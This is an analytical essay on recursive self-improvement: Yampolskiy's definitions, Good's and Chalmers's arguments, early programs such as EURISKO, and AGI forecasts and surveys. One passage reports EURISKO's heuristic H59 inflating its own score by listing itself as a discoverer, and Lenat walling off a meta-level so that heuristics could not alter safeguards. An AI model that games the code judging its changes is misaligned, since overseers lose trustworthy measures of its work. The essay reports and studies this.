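# Recursive self-improvement as a theoretical concept, and the forecasts that prompted its study

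## What recursive self-improvement means, and what was claimed about it in 2015

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is a process in which a system improves itself and thereby becomes better at making further improvements. The system is usually imagined as a computer program. Version 1 writes version 2, which is a better programmer and writes a version 3 that version 1 could not have written, and so on. In February 2015, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy described RSI in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* as "a purely theoretical concept with no working RSI software known to exist". He considered it important to analyse what properties such software would have because many people had predicted that it might become a reality in the 21st century.

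A single working program would refute the claim that RSI was purely theoretical. The appeal to forecasts is harder to check, because Yampolskiy gives no reference for the words "many have predicted". Earlier in the paper he quotes I. J. Good, Marvin Minsky and John von Neumann on machines that produce better machines, but none of the three quotations contains a date, and Minsky admits in his that it is hard to say how close the threshold is.

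### Good's argument

The quotations do supply an argument, and its standard form is Good's. Good, a statistician, had been working towards the idea for years. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959) he wrote that people could have a good enough machine design an even better one, and that an "explosion" would follow. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962) he sketched a route. People would build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, then one with that of a baby at many times the expense, and then a baby Newton for a small percentage more. They would educate this machine, explain to it how it is built, and have it design a successor that is both bigger and much more economical.

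Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, argued from a definition instead. With the missing steps filled in, the argument runs:

1. Call a machine ultraintelligent if it far surpasses any person, however clever, in every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine can design better machines than any that people can design.
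4. People designed the first ultraintelligent machine. That machine can therefore design one better than itself.
5. The same reasoning applies to its successor, and to the successor's successor. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion", and concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need ever make.

Good went almost directly from step 2 to the explosion. The philosopher David Chalmers supplied the reasoning in between in *The Singularity* (2010), and so identified where the argument is most open to attack. Step 4 yields one machine better than its designer. For the sequence to continue, each increase in intelligence has to bring a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Chalmers called this the proportionality thesis and listed ways it could fail. Intelligence might have a ceiling, more intelligent systems might not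 be better designers, or the returns might shrink, so that a 10% increase in intelligence yields 5% in the next generation and 2.5% in the one after.

He also noted that the conclusion depends on how intelligence is measured. An argument that works on one scale will almost certainly fail on some other, perhaps a logarithmic one, so the scale has to match what people ordinarily mean by "far more intelligent". The thesis only has to hold for one class of systems over a limited number of steps (Chalmers suggests a hundred), provided those steps add up to superintelligence.

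Good's argument starts with a machine that already surpasses everyone, which he expected people to build by 2000. The idea of a *seed AI*, the first program able to start recursive self-improvement, puts the start earlier. LessWrong's *Seed AI*, an entry on a discussion site about AI and rationality, credits the term to the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky and describes a general AI that begins with minimal intelligence and rewrites its own source code, without human intervention, until it reaches or passes the human level. Yampolskiy's seed also rewrites itself, but he defined it as the smallest program that could start the process and guessed that it would need roughly human intelligence, though he did not exclude less. He also assumed that the seed would be the smartest general AI in existence, since otherwise people would use the smarter one.

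### Three levels of change

Yampolskiy sorted self-modifying programs into three levels by what their changes to themselves achieve. This requires a definition of improvement. A program with a single job improves if it solves the same problems faster, with less memory or with fewer errors. For a general-purpose program, a gain in one area may come with a loss in another, and it is unclear how to rank a version that is better at chess against one that is better at poker. Yampolskiy defined improvement as a "higher degree of intelligence", approximated by IQ tests adapted to machines, but this leaves the ranking problem largely unsolved. His three levels are easier to apply than this definition.

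*Self-modification* changes a program's own code without improving the program. Some computer viruses, for example, rewrite themselves to evade detection software but still do exactly what they did before.

*Weak self-improvement* makes a system better at its task while the procedure that improves it stays the same. Yampolskiy's main example is the genetic algorithm, which produces many variants of a solution, scores them against a fixed measure and builds the next round from the best. He and several colleagues had once applied one to a printer's halftone patterns, a use in which the patterns get better but the method of breeding and scoring them doesn't. Gains come quickly at first, while easy improvements remain, and then become rarer and smaller.

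In *recursive self-improvement*, a system improves the part of itself, or the procedure, that proposes and selects changes. Yampolskiy required the new software at each stage to be better than the original at optimising future versions. He thought that only this kind of improvement could replace the whole algorithm with a completely different approach, and do so several times. He knew of no program that did this, so an example has to be imaginary. A printer program might tune some patterns, devise a better way of searching for patterns, and then use that method to devise an even better one.

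A program can repeatedly improve its own code without achieving recursive self-improvement. For example, a compiler translates what programmers write into instructions a machine can run, and it may also optimise the code for speed. Such a compiler can be applied to its own source code. Yampolskiy, drawing on Francis Heylighen, put the likely gain at perhaps 20% on the first application and 3% on the second, with no further gain after a few more. He classed this as weak self-improvement. The new compiler runs faster, but it has no optimisations that the old one lacked.

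Later in 2015, in *Analysis of Types of Self-Improving Software*, a conference version of the same material, Yampolskiy added that recursive self-improvement is a kind of self-improvement, which is itself a kind of self-modification. Programs that modify or improve themselves were already common, as he said, but that is not evidence that any of them improves itself recursively.

Yampolskiy also distinguished acquiring resources from inventing them. More memory, a faster processor or a better network connection will improve the performance of almost any system. He called this linear scaling and did not count it as recursive self-improvement, because the system does not become better at improving itself. A program that buys more memory learns nothing that makes its next purchase more productive, however much it buys. To qualify, it would have to engineer a faster type of memory, which takes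 design ability and produces something nobody could have bought before.

The rule is sensible, but some cases are hard to classify under it. A program that searches for improvements may well find more of them when it has more memory, and its designers would have trouble telling whether it had become better at improving or only larger. Good had counted growth as self-improvement. In 1962 he worried that a selfish machine might not want to design its own replacement, and he suggested letting it improve itself instead, "for example, by becoming larger". Yampolskiy thought that better hardware mostly speeds a system up, and that improvements to the ability to improve have to come from new algorithms.

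### Who does the improving

If most of the code changes from one generation to the next, it is unclear what the "self" in self-improvement refers to. In 2015, Yampolskiy suggested avoiding the question by reading RSI as "Recursive Source-code Improvement", in which the system tries to create a different system that is better at achieving the same goals. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) avoids the question in a similar way, by treating "self" as a purely structural word that means only that the improvement process refers back to itself.

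In *direct* RSI the system makes all the modifications itself, as a seed AI would. In *indirect* RSI people and AI systems, or several AI systems, improve the next system together. Yampolskiy expected combining people and machines to have advantages, since such teams had done well at chess and theorem proving. He saw a limited version of this in computer scientists who used ever better tools to build better AI, but he would not call it self-improvement, because "the scientists themselves remain unenhanced".

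His reason follows from the definition. In 2015 the improver was almost always a human researcher. The software got better every year, but the gains mostly stayed in the product because the researcher's brain did not improve with it.

One can object that Yampolskiy defined the improver too narrowly. A researcher with a good compiler, a good debugger and a library of tested code is more productive than the same researcher without them. If better tools help the team build still better tools, the team as a whole gets better at improving itself, even if nobody on it becomes more intelligent. Yampolskiy partly conceded this, since in the same passage where he declines to call the arrangement self-improvement, he classifies it as indirect recursive improvement. The disagreement is about what counts as part of the system, and his paper does not settle it.

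Later writers have mostly used the wider definition. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) allows recursive improvement to come from a combination of AI agents, people, automated evaluators and computing infrastructure, with no single AI rewriting itself. It still requires that the improvements made in one cycle add to the capacity for further improvement, a condition that serves the same purpose as Yampolskiy's objection. Using more AI in the laboratory does not by itself meet that condition, and neither does a better component that leaves the system's general research ability unchanged.

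### Two standards in one paper

Yampolskiy's introduction gives two different tests for RSI in consecutive sentences. The weaker test requires a system to get better with time and also "better at getting better". Under the stronger test, a true RSI system avoids diminishing returns. It keeps making significant improvements, which grow more substantial with time, and the process is open-ended. A small invented example shows that the stronger property does not follow from the weaker one, although the wording suggests that it does.

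Suppose a program spends a week making its own code faster, and each new version does the same. The gains shrink from one version to the next, as in Chalmers's series. To test its ability to improve code, each version also spends a week working on a fresh copy of version 1.

| Version doing the work | Speed gained on its own code | Speed gained on version 1's code |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
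| 2 | 5% | 12% |
| 3 | 2.5% | 13% |

The right-hand column shows that the program gets better at improving code. With the same starting code and the same amount of time, version 2 achieves more than version 1, and version 3 more than version 2, so the program meets the modest standard. The middle column still shows diminishing returns, because each version works on code from which its predecessors have already taken the easy gains. If the gains on its own code keep halving, no later version will be more than about 21% faster than version 1.

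No physical machine could meet the demanding standard if it is taken literally, because computation has ultimate physical limits, a point Yampolskiy himself called indisputable. His *On the Limits of Recursively Self-Improving AGI*, from the same year, repeats both standards and then discusses obstacles ranging from those limits to bugs that accumulate from one version to the next. Elsewhere he was less strict, proposing to classify RSI software by the number of improvements it can make, starting with a system capable of a single fundamental one. He allowed that every such system might be limited to a finite number of improvements. He also thought that a process that ended far above the present level would still look like superintelligence to us. A workable version of the demanding standard would therefore be that improvements do not shrink over some long stretch, which is close to what Chalmers's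 limited form of the proportionality thesis requires.

Whether RSI exists depends on the standard used, and that was already true in 2015. The conference version of Yampolskiy's paper credits the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber with the first concrete algorithms for RSI, beginning with a 1987 thesis that applied genetic programming to itself to evolve better genetic programming. It also keeps the sentence saying that no working RSI software exists. The two statements are easiest to reconcile if "RSI" has a weaker meaning in the first.

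The definitions have not converged since. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey, finds that authors use "self-improvement" for models that revise a single answer, models that train on data they generated, agents that rewrite their own code and systems that conduct AI research. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) restates Yampolskiy's three levels and concludes that no deployed system has convincingly reached the top one. However, its definition of that level combines the two standards, a better ability to improve and a potentially unbounded loop.

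*From Grind to Grasp* (2026) defines the modest standard in measurable terms. A system achieves "recursive gain" when the successor it helps to build is a more efficient improver, meaning that the successor can make the next improvement of similar size with less work, or get further with the same resources and information. RSI then requires such gains to continue along a sequence of systems. *From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas* (2026) requires only that an AI system take part in modifying itself, keep the modifications, and use the revised system in its later work and later improvement. The revised system need not be any better at improving, so a program that Yampolskiy would have classified as weak self-improvement could satisfy this definition.

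## Why no program qualified by 2015

Decades before Yampolskiy wrote, people had built programs that changed their own methods. A *swap test* would show whether any of them met his modest standard of getting better at getting better. An experimenter gives an earlier and a later version of the improver (whatever proposes and selects the changes) the same starting system and budget, then compares the systems they produce. If the later version produces a better system, the improver has improved. The demanding standard also requires a long run of improvements that do not shrink. Published accounts of the early programs contain little evidence on whether they met either standard, so we have to judge them partly by how they worked.

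### EURISKO

*EURISKO* (1983), by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat, described a program that searched for new heuristics, or rules of thumb, including heuristics for finding heuristics. The program grew out of his earlier AM, which explored elementary mathematics but could not add to its 243 heuristics. AM stored each concept as a short LISP program that tested whether something was an example of the concept. It edited this code and examined what the result defined. To generalise "set of sets", for instance, it could replace "set" with "list", which gave a working definition of a broader concept.

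AM did well at first, but its progress tapered off. Lenat and Brown's *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* attributes this to AM's inability to discover powerful new heuristics for the fields it uncovered. Lenat also wrote that, in hindsight, it looked "much more like a fluke that AM worked". LISP, he explained, expresses common mathematical functions so briefly that a blind edit to one useful definition often yields another. As AM built on its own discoveries, its definitions grew from a couple of lines to half a page, and edits to the longer code seldom produced anything useful.

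Lenat's remedy was EURISKO, which stored heuristics in the same form as mathematical concepts so that heuristics could operate on one another. For years the results were terrible. Each heuristic consisted of two large blocks of LISP, an IF part and a THEN part, some over a page long, and edits almost always produced useless rules. Lenat, later with the program's help, split the blocks into many specialised slots, and the average piece of code shrank from 60 lines to 3. Edits then began to produce valid heuristics. EURISKO also invented new slots, on average one for every seven heuristics it found.

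EURISKO once changed its own method of improvement. A heuristic called H12 had a good record, so another heuristic led EURISKO to generalise it by replacing an AND in its conditions with an OR. The new version passed the first relevance check much more often but was truly relevant no more often than before. EURISKO deleted it and wrote several rules that would have prevented the mistake. After a trial period, it kept a rule against replacing AND with OR in a heuristic's conditions, which affects how it makes later heuristics.

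EURISKO is best known for winning at Traveller, a wargame in which each player designs a fleet of spaceships on a budget of a trillion credits. Lenat typed in 146 concepts to represent the game. The program then varied its fleets, fought simulated battles and turned the differences between winners and losers into design rules. Most players brought about 20 large ships to the national tournament in 1981. EURISKO's 96 ships, most of them slow, heavily armoured and equipped with small weapons, beat them all. The organisers changed the rules, and in 1982 EURISKO won again with a different fleet. One of its design rules from 1981, to choose nearly extreme designs, quickly led to a ship that filled a key role in the 1982 fleet.

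This is some evidence that learning in one round helped in the next, but a person took part in both rounds, and any recursion was indirect. After every 12 hours or so of machine time, Lenat reviewed the results, removed heuristics he considered invalid and rewarded those he liked. He gave himself 60% of the credit for winning and EURISKO 40%, and thought neither could have won alone. The journalist George Johnson wrote that the program had discovered its principles "with some help from its inventor", which understates Lenat's share.

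EURISKO's discoveries were also narrow. Under the rules of the game, for example, a hit on a ship's crew reduced their number to the next lower power of ten. EURISKO designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101, so the first hit left 100, which was still enough. Lenat acknowledged that most of its findings concerned loopholes like this and had little to do with real naval design.

A less famous experiment comes closer to a swap test. Lenat had EURISKO simulate biological evolution, and it worked out which mutations went well together. One generation, for example, produced an animal with thicker, whiter fur, more fat and smaller ears. The animals improved quickly when the program's rules guided mutation, but hardly at all when mutation was random. The later improver thus did better than the earlier one on the same sort of problem. However, Lenat gives no figures, and producing better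 animals is not the same as finding rules in a better way. The experiment supports one step of improvement in the improver, but a recursive process needs a chain of such steps.

EURISKO could in principle edit the code that controlled its own work, which Lenat had stored as editable concepts for that purpose. But edits to this code "always resulted in bugs", which he blamed partly on the program's limited programming ability. A heuristic called H59 also reached a value of 999 out of 1,000 by adding its own name to the list of discoverers whenever the program made a valuable conjecture. Because heuristics had access to all the code, they could have altered any safeguard too, so Lenat closed off a small "meta-level" that the rest of the system could not modify.

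In mathematics, the program considered about a thousand new concepts in 500 hours. Two hundred were interesting, including 11 valuable new heuristics, but it found no powerful heuristics specific to set theory or number theory. Lenat was still optimistic in 1983. He explained the failures of AM and of his first attempts at EURISKO, but it is less clear why the later version went no further. Tom Dietterich, a computer scientist at Oregon State University, called AM a methodological failure because nobody had run follow-up studies on the causes of its successes and failures. Haase (1987), in the MIT working paper *Discovery Systems*, considered it unusual that Lenat had tried to explain and repair AM's problems, since AI researchers usually dropped a project after a few examples.

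Yampolskiy surveyed self-improving software in 2015 without mentioning EURISKO. EURISKO arguably met the modest standard in a few narrow fields, with a person helping to select the changes, but it did not meet the demanding standard.

### Genetic programming and Schmidhuber's self-improvers

Genetic programming applies the genetic algorithm to whole programs, recombining and altering the best of them in each round. But the scoring, the ways of altering programs and the rule for choosing parents normally stay the same.

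Hall wrote in *Self-improving AI* (2007) that genetic programming hit the same limit on complexity as AM and EURISKO, because all three depended on search. Search becomes harder as programs get longer because the number of possible programs grows exponentially. If each position can hold any of ten instructions, there are 100,000 programs of length 5 and 10²⁰ of length 20. Selection helps only if some small changes lead towards a better program, but in a large program almost any random change causes an error, as Lenat had found when EURISKO edited LISP.

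Schmidhuber's thesis, which applied genetic programming to itself, directly addressed the fixed part of the method. Yampolskiy also counted two later lines of Schmidhuber's work as early RSI algorithms. One was incremental self-improvement, in which a program contains instructions that can change the program itself, including how it learns. The success-story algorithm undoes these changes unless the rate of reward has risen since the program made them, and the program can't change that criterion.

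Yampolskiy says this system could already solve complex tasks. That is a *product claim*, meaning that the final system is better. RSI also requires a *process claim*, meaning that the process of improvement accumulates, repeats or gets better. If a program modifies itself a hundred times and then solves a maze, that supports the product claim, but supporting the process claim would require comparing the hundredth modification with the first. Yampolskiy reports no such comparison.

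The other line of work used recurrent neural networks, which take their own outputs as inputs, to inspect and change their own learning rule. In 2001 Schmidhuber's former student Sepp Hochreiter had a working network that learned what Yampolskiy called "an excellent learning algorithm", at least for quadratic functions. Learning itself improved, so this work could meet the modest standard. But the learning algorithm was produced by gradient descent, an ordinary training method that did not itself change. The new algorithm could learn a quadratic function quickly, but it didn't design a better algorithm. The work therefore counts as RSI only if one extra level of learning is enough to meet the definition.

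### AERA

The boldest claim before 2015 is in the title of a 2013 paper by Eric Nivel, Kristinn Thórisson and colleagues, *Bounded Recursive Self-Improvement*. Their system was called AERA (Autocatalytic Endogenous Reflective Architecture). In Yampolskiy's summary, the work treats a self-improving system as an autocatalytic set, a collection in which each element can be created by other elements. Such a system can maintain and update itself, and can analyse and rewrite its own structure. Its autonomy from its designers is "bounded" in that some elements are closed to self-modification.

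Nivel and Thórisson thought that such a system had to test its changes by experiment, because proving them correct in advance was intractable. Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, by contrast, is a design that rewrites itself only after proving that the change is useful.

The properties make RSI possible but don't show that it happens. A system can replace all its parts from within without improving, as a forest does. Replacements that are better at the system's task aren't enough either, because the modest standard requires them to be better at producing further replacements. AERA's fixed elements don't disqualify it, since EURISKO needed some too, but they might limit how far it could improve, which matters for the demanding standard. Yampolskiy called the work a proposed formalisation and wrote that no working RSI software existed, but he didn't say why AERA fell short.

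### A compiler applied to itself

The self-applied compiler was never a serious candidate, but it shows most clearly how self-improvement can stop. Yampolskiy suggested gains of 20% and then 3%, which together multiply the speed by 1.20 × 1.03 = 1.236. He gave no figures for later rounds, so each later gain in the table is assumed to be 15% of the one before, the same ratio as 3% to 20%.

| Application | Gain in speed | Total gain |
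|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20.00% |
| 2 | 3% | 23.60% |
| 3 | 0.45% | 24.16% |
| 4 | 0.07% | 24.24% |
| Limit | 0% | 24.25% |

If the percentages instead mean running time saved, the first two rounds cut running time to 0.80 × 0.97 = 77.6% of the original, which makes the compiler about 1.29 times as fast, but it still stops improving almost immediately.

An optimising compiler must not change what a program does, so it cannot give itself new optimisations when it compiles itself. A second round can gain a little only because it starts from code that the first round has already optimised. Once the compiler returns its own code unchanged, it has reached a fixed point, and every later round will return the same code.

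A swap test gives the same result. Given the same program to optimise, the first and last versions return identical code, but the last version finishes sooner. In the same amount of time, it would optimise about 24% more programs.

These numbers are illustrations, not measurements, and other systems need not follow the same series. Yampolskiy concluded from them that systems with positive feedback always end up in a state they cannot leave. Even if this is true, it does not establish how much a system might improve before reaching that state.

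### Reasons to think it was early

The part of the compiler that makes improvements never changes. Yampolskiy reports that Yudkowsky called this non-recursive optimisation, in which one component optimises another. The description also fits ordinary genetic programming, but it fits EURISKO less well, since EURISKO changed many of its heuristics. The case of H59 suggests that a self-improving program may need some fixed parts, because a program that can rewrite the code that judges its changes can give them high scores without improving. Yampolskiy left open whether parts such as a program's goals or its verification code would have to stay the same. A fixed optimiser explains why the simplest candidates stopped improving, but letting every part change would not have solved the problem.

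Every candidate program also found its easy gains first. This alone explains little, because what counts as easy depends on who is searching. Lenat thought mathematicians had explored elementary mathematics so thoroughly that a program had little left to find there. But in the design of three-dimensional computer chips, which was then new, EURISKO found an interesting device about once in every 500 plausible candidates. Hall offered biological evolution as a counterexample to the idea that searches must stop producing discoveries. Evolution also builds structures that enlarge the space it has to search, so by the same reasoning it should have stalled at single-celled life. He argued that something in the way genes represent bodies must keep the search manageable, and that software might be able to use the same technique, but he could not say what it was.

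Even a program that found a real improvement would have had trouble confirming it. Turchin (2018), in *Levels of Self-Improvement in AI and their Implications for AI Safety*, reports a chess programmer's estimate that it takes more than 10,000 games, or about a day on a home computer, to confirm that a new version of a chess program is 1% better. His example, 5,050 wins to 4,950, suggests that the true number is much higher. If the two versions were equally strong and there were no draws, the new one would still get at least that lead by luck about one time in six. With the same percentage lead over 40,000 games, the chance falls to about one in 40.

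Chess is an easy case because every game has a clear result. A program meant to improve its general intelligence would need a test of general intelligence, including a way to test intelligence above its own level. Yampolskiy considered that problem unsolved. The lack of such a test would have slowed any general self-improver in 2015, but it can't explain why narrow ones stalled. EURISKO had a simulator that could determine within half an hour which of two fleets was better, but Lenat still had to throw out bad rules.

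The better explanation for EURISKO is that it was a poor programmer. Besides its failures with the control code, its work on LISP provides a small example. LISP has two tests of whether things are the same: EQ, which is fast and strict, and EQUAL, which is slower and more tolerant. EURISKO found that EQ could often stand in for EQUAL and went through its own code replacing one with the other. Lenat wrote that most of these changes were "downright bugs", though a few improved the program.

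Automatic programming, the attempt to have computers write programs, was a strong branch of AI for its first 25 years, but Hall reported in 2007 that it had largely disappeared. He passed on Lou Steinberg's explanation that a specification is useful only if it is much simpler than the program it describes, and that understanding such a specification can take any amount of knowledge about the real world. Hall expected the first human-level AIs to be "secretaries and truck drivers, not programmers". Programs built on language models have since made coding one of AI's strongest skills, so at least this obstacle was temporary.

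Computing power was scarce too. Running on a personal workstation, EURISKO spent 1,300 hours on Traveller and about ten times as long on chip design. In 2007, Hall estimated that only the ten or so fastest supercomputers in the world could run a human-level AI, and that even one of these, working on nothing else, would only approximate a normal human intelligence. Their owners also needed them for other work. Faster machines would have let the early programs try more changes and test them more thoroughly. But they would not have moved the compiler past its fixed point, and a program whose edits to its control code always caused bugs would mostly have produced bugs faster. Scarce computing power and the lack of a competent improver together explain the absence of a working system better than scarce computing power alone.

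### The bootstrap fallacy

All these explanations allow that RSI might work later. Some critics thought the repeated failures pointed to a deeper problem. They called the belief that a machine can keep learning and improving itself indefinitely the "bootstrap fallacy". Hall traced the critics' view to decades of learning systems that had stopped improving at a disappointingly low level. He agreed that it was true of many particular machines and that the experimental evidence so far supported it, but he questioned extending it to all possible machines.

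The critics have a theoretical argument as well as the historical record. To learn quickly, a system needs a bias, a tendency to prefer some kinds of explanation to others, and the stronger its bias, the fewer things it can learn. If every usable learner is limited in this way, none can improve without end. Hall replied that a group can escape this limit even if its individual members cannot. A scientist may hold on to the wrong theory for a lifetime, but a scientific community contains people with many different biases, and some of those biases eventually suit the problem. He saw no upper limit to what science can learn, and concluded that a machine able to emulate the scientific community could improve itself without limit.

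His reply shows that a group need not share the limits of a single learner. It doesn't show that anyone can build the machine, and not having seen a limit to science is weaker evidence than showing that none exists. But the critics deny only unlimited self-improvement, so their conclusion applies to the demanding standard. A program that gets better at improving itself ten times and then stops would not contradict them.

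Yampolskiy sketched an argument that no program can gain the ability to solve a new problem by rewriting itself. Suppose a program cannot solve a certain problem, rewrites itself, and then solves it. The rewriting was part of the solution, so the program could solve the problem all along, which contradicts the assumption. This argument confuses what a program can do now with what it can become able to do. By the same reasoning, nobody could learn calculus, because anyone able to do it after a year of study could already do it today.

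Hall believed that unlimited self-improvement was possible, but that it would require a community of AIs at the level of research scientists. An AI with the abilities of an average person would not be enough. He also thought that even with a complete theory of the mind, which nobody had, turning it into working software would take years.

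## Forecasts up to 2015 that placed such software in this century

Yampolskiy named nobody when he wrote that "many have predicted" RSI software for the 21st century, so any list of the people he meant is a reconstruction. The best clue is a review he had published two months earlier, *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2014). It begins with the many researchers who expected people to create artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human abilities, within twenty to one hundred years. Counted from 2014, that is 2034 to 2114, which runs past the end of the century. More importantly, like nearly all forecasts of the period, theirs were of human-level AI, which need not improve itself recursively.

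### Individual forecasts

The table lists forecasts by six writers and how they stand in October 2026.

| Forecaster | Event | Date | Basis | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good, 1965 | Ultraintelligent machine | More likely than not by 2000 | Personal judgement | Failed |
| Solomonoff, 1985 | Runaway growth among self-improving AIs | About 8 years after human-level AIs start on it | Mathematical model | No fixed date |
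| Moravec, 1988 | Human-level AI on a supercomputer | By 2010 | Growth in computing power | Failed |
| Vinge, 1993 | Greater-than-human intelligence | 2005 to 2030 | Growth in computing power | Open |
| Moravec, 1998 | Human-level AI, then AI far beyond it | 2040, then 2050 | Growth in computing power | Open |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | Human-level AI, then the "singularity" | 2029, then 2045 | Exponential trends | Open |
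| Chalmers, 2010 | Human-level AI | More likely than not by 2100 | Philosophical argument and judgement | Open |

*How We're Predicting AI*, Armstrong and Sotala's 2012 study of past forecasts, cites one that Good made in 1962 as an example of a prediction based simply on the predictor's feelings.

In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated the power of the human brain at about ten trillion calculations a second and expected a supercomputer to match it by 2010. Japan's Earth Simulator passed that speed in 2002, but it was used to run climate models and did not produce a human-level AI. Armstrong and Sotala describe a category of forecasts in which AI arrives once computers reach some measure of the brain's capacity. This argument works only if AI requires no new ideas, and they found that forecasters often did not show this.

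The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge also based his forecast mainly on improvements in hardware. He wrote in 1993 that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. The thirty years ended in 2023 without a machine that was generally more intelligent than people, but his wider range has four years left.

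In an earlier book, the inventor Ray Kurzweil had proposed a "Law of Time and Chaos", in which biological evolution, technology and computing are examples of one accelerating process. He used it, together with Moore's law (the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip), to calculate when the singularity would come. Armstrong and Sotala considered the evidence for Moore's law strong, but noted that the main evidence for the Law of Time and Chaos was Kurzweil's own expertise. Chalmers was more cautious than Kurzweil. He thought the main obstacle was software and said he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, but he put its probability before 2100 at over one half.

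Only Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI research, forecast how long self-improvement itself would take. In *The Time Scale of Artificial Intelligence* (1985) he considered a community of human-level AIs that work on making themselves faster. If they need four years to double their speed, then two, then one and so on, the intervals add up to eight years, at which point the model gives infinite speed. The forecast does not specify when the process begins. Moravec's later dates imply a gap of ten years between human-level AI and AI far beyond it, and Kurzweil's imply sixteen between human-level AI and the singularity.

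### Surveys of researchers

People with striking views may be the most likely to volunteer forecasts, a bias that surveys partly correct. The table gives the median year by which respondents saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of human-level machine intelligence, roughly a machine that does most or all human work as well as people. The last two columns give their median probability that machines would greatly surpass people within 2 or 30 years after that.

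| People surveyed | Replies | 10% | 50% | 90% | Superhuman within 2 years | Within 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI-09 conference, 2009 (passing a Turing test) | 21 | 2020 | 2040 | 2075 | – | – |
| Winter Intelligence conference, 2011 | 35 (about 41%) | 2028 | 2050 | 2150 | – | – |
| Philosophy and Theory of AI conference, polled 2012 | 43 of 88 | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 | 10% | 60% |
| AGI conferences, polled 2012 | 72 of 111 | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 | 15% | 90% |
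| Greek AI association, polled 2013 | 26 of about 250 | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 | 5% | 55% |
| 100 most cited AI authors, polled 2013 | 29 of 100 | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 | 5% | 50% |
| All four groups, 2012–13 | 170 of 549 (31%) | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 | 10% | 75% |

For *How long until human-level AI?* (2011), Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel surveyed 21 people at AGI-09, a conference for researchers who aim directly at general AI. Seventeen reported doing AI research, and six were PhD students. The response rate is unknown. AI Impacts, a project that studies AI forecasts, says in its summary *AGI-09 Survey* that people at such a conference probably expect human-level AI much sooner than others in the field do.

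The respondents estimated dates for four milestones. For three of them, the median dates for a 50% chance of success were close together: 2030 for solving problems as well as a third-grade schoolchild, 2040 for the Turing test (conversing well enough to pass as a person) and 2045 for Nobel-quality science. But the respondents disagreed about the order. One thought the Turing test was harder than Nobel-quality science, because the machine would have to hide its mental superiority. Another pointed out that progress in language processing might let a program pass a third-grade exam without being as intelligent as a third-grader.

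The fourth milestone was superhuman intelligence. *How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel, 2010), a magazine article about the results, reports a consensus that it would come last or at the same time as the others. In a blog post about the survey, Elhefnawy (2010) wrote that 11 of the 21 respondents expected it by the 2040s and nine answered "never", which would be a much deeper split than the consensus on order suggests. His count deserves some caution, however, because the magazine article mentions no "never" answers.

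Sandberg and Bostrom (2011), in *Machine Intelligence Survey*, used a stricter definition of a human-level machine, one that could substitute for people in virtually all cognitive tasks, including those that need scientific creativity, common sense or social skills. They asked participants for the year by which such a machine was 50% likely to exist, assuming that no global catastrophe halts progress. The middle half of the answers ran from 2040 to 2080, and the latest was 3050. Two of the 35 participants thought such a machine impossible. Sandberg and Bostrom did not ask how soon superhuman machines would follow, and they described the survey as an informal poll of a self-selected group.

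*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports the largest of the three surveys and the only one with a question about that step. Müller and Bostrom polled four groups between November 2012 and May 2013. They defined high-level machine intelligence as a machine that can "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human", and asked respondents to assume that science continues without major disruption. They then asked how likely it was that machine intelligence would greatly surpass every human in most professions within 2 years and within 30 years of such a machine.

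The overall median of 2040 largely reflects the participants in the AGI conferences, who supplied 72 of the 170 replies and whose own median was 2040. The medians of the other three groups lie between 2048 and 2050. The overall medians also exclude respondents who answered "never", 7 for the 50% date and 28 for the 90% date. If those 28 are counted as later than any year, the median of all the answers falls at about the 60th percentile of those who named a year, so 2075 is somewhat too early for the 90% date.

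The answers are also not entirely consistent. When Müller and Bostrom asked which research approaches might contribute most to such a machine, 17.8% of respondents, or about 30 people, chose the option that no method will ever contribute, but only 7 said its probability would never reach 50%. Some respondents may have read the option differently or answered in a hurry.

Sceptics may also have chosen not to respond. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a well-known critic of AI, refused to answer and called the questionnaire biased and "a waste of time". To check for this, Müller and Bostrom pressed 28 people who had not replied and got three more answers. They found no sign in these answers that non-respondents expected later dates, but three answers are weak evidence about the 379 people who did not reply.

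Other polls differ widely. At AGI-11, another conference in the AGI-09 series, nearly half of 60 respondents expected AGI before 2030 and nearly 90% before 2100, according to AI Impacts' *AGI-11 survey*. At AI@50, a 2006 conference at Dartmouth College with many prominent AI researchers, participants voted on the earliest time at which machines could simulate learning and "every other aspect of human intelligence". Of the 123 votes, which Müller and Bostrom obtained from the organisers, 50 were for never and 50 for more than 50 years. "Every other aspect" is an extreme standard, and "more than 50 years" could still mean this century. Even so, only a small minority of this group expected human-level AI by 2056. Yampolskiy was right to write "many" rather than "most".

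### From human-level machines to self-improving ones

None of these surveys included a question about recursive self-improvement (RSI). Their answers support Yampolskiy's sentence only with the further premise that human-level machines will improve themselves recursively. Muehlhauser (2012) claimed separately that there is a substantial chance of human-level AI before 2100 and that, if it comes, there is a good chance vastly superhuman AI will follow through an intelligence explosion. Yampolskiy wrote that even the possibility of RSI was unproven, and he considered it an open problem whether any system can deliberately invent one more capable than itself.

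How strong the extra premise has to be depends on how human-level is defined. Müller and Bostrom define it as doing most jobs as well as a typical person. A machine could meet this definition and still contribute nothing to designing its successor, because a typical person can't design an AI system and AI research is only one of thousands of professions. Sandberg and Bostrom's definition includes scientific creativity, which is closer to what self-improvement requires. The 2009 survey's milestone of Nobel-quality science may be closer still.

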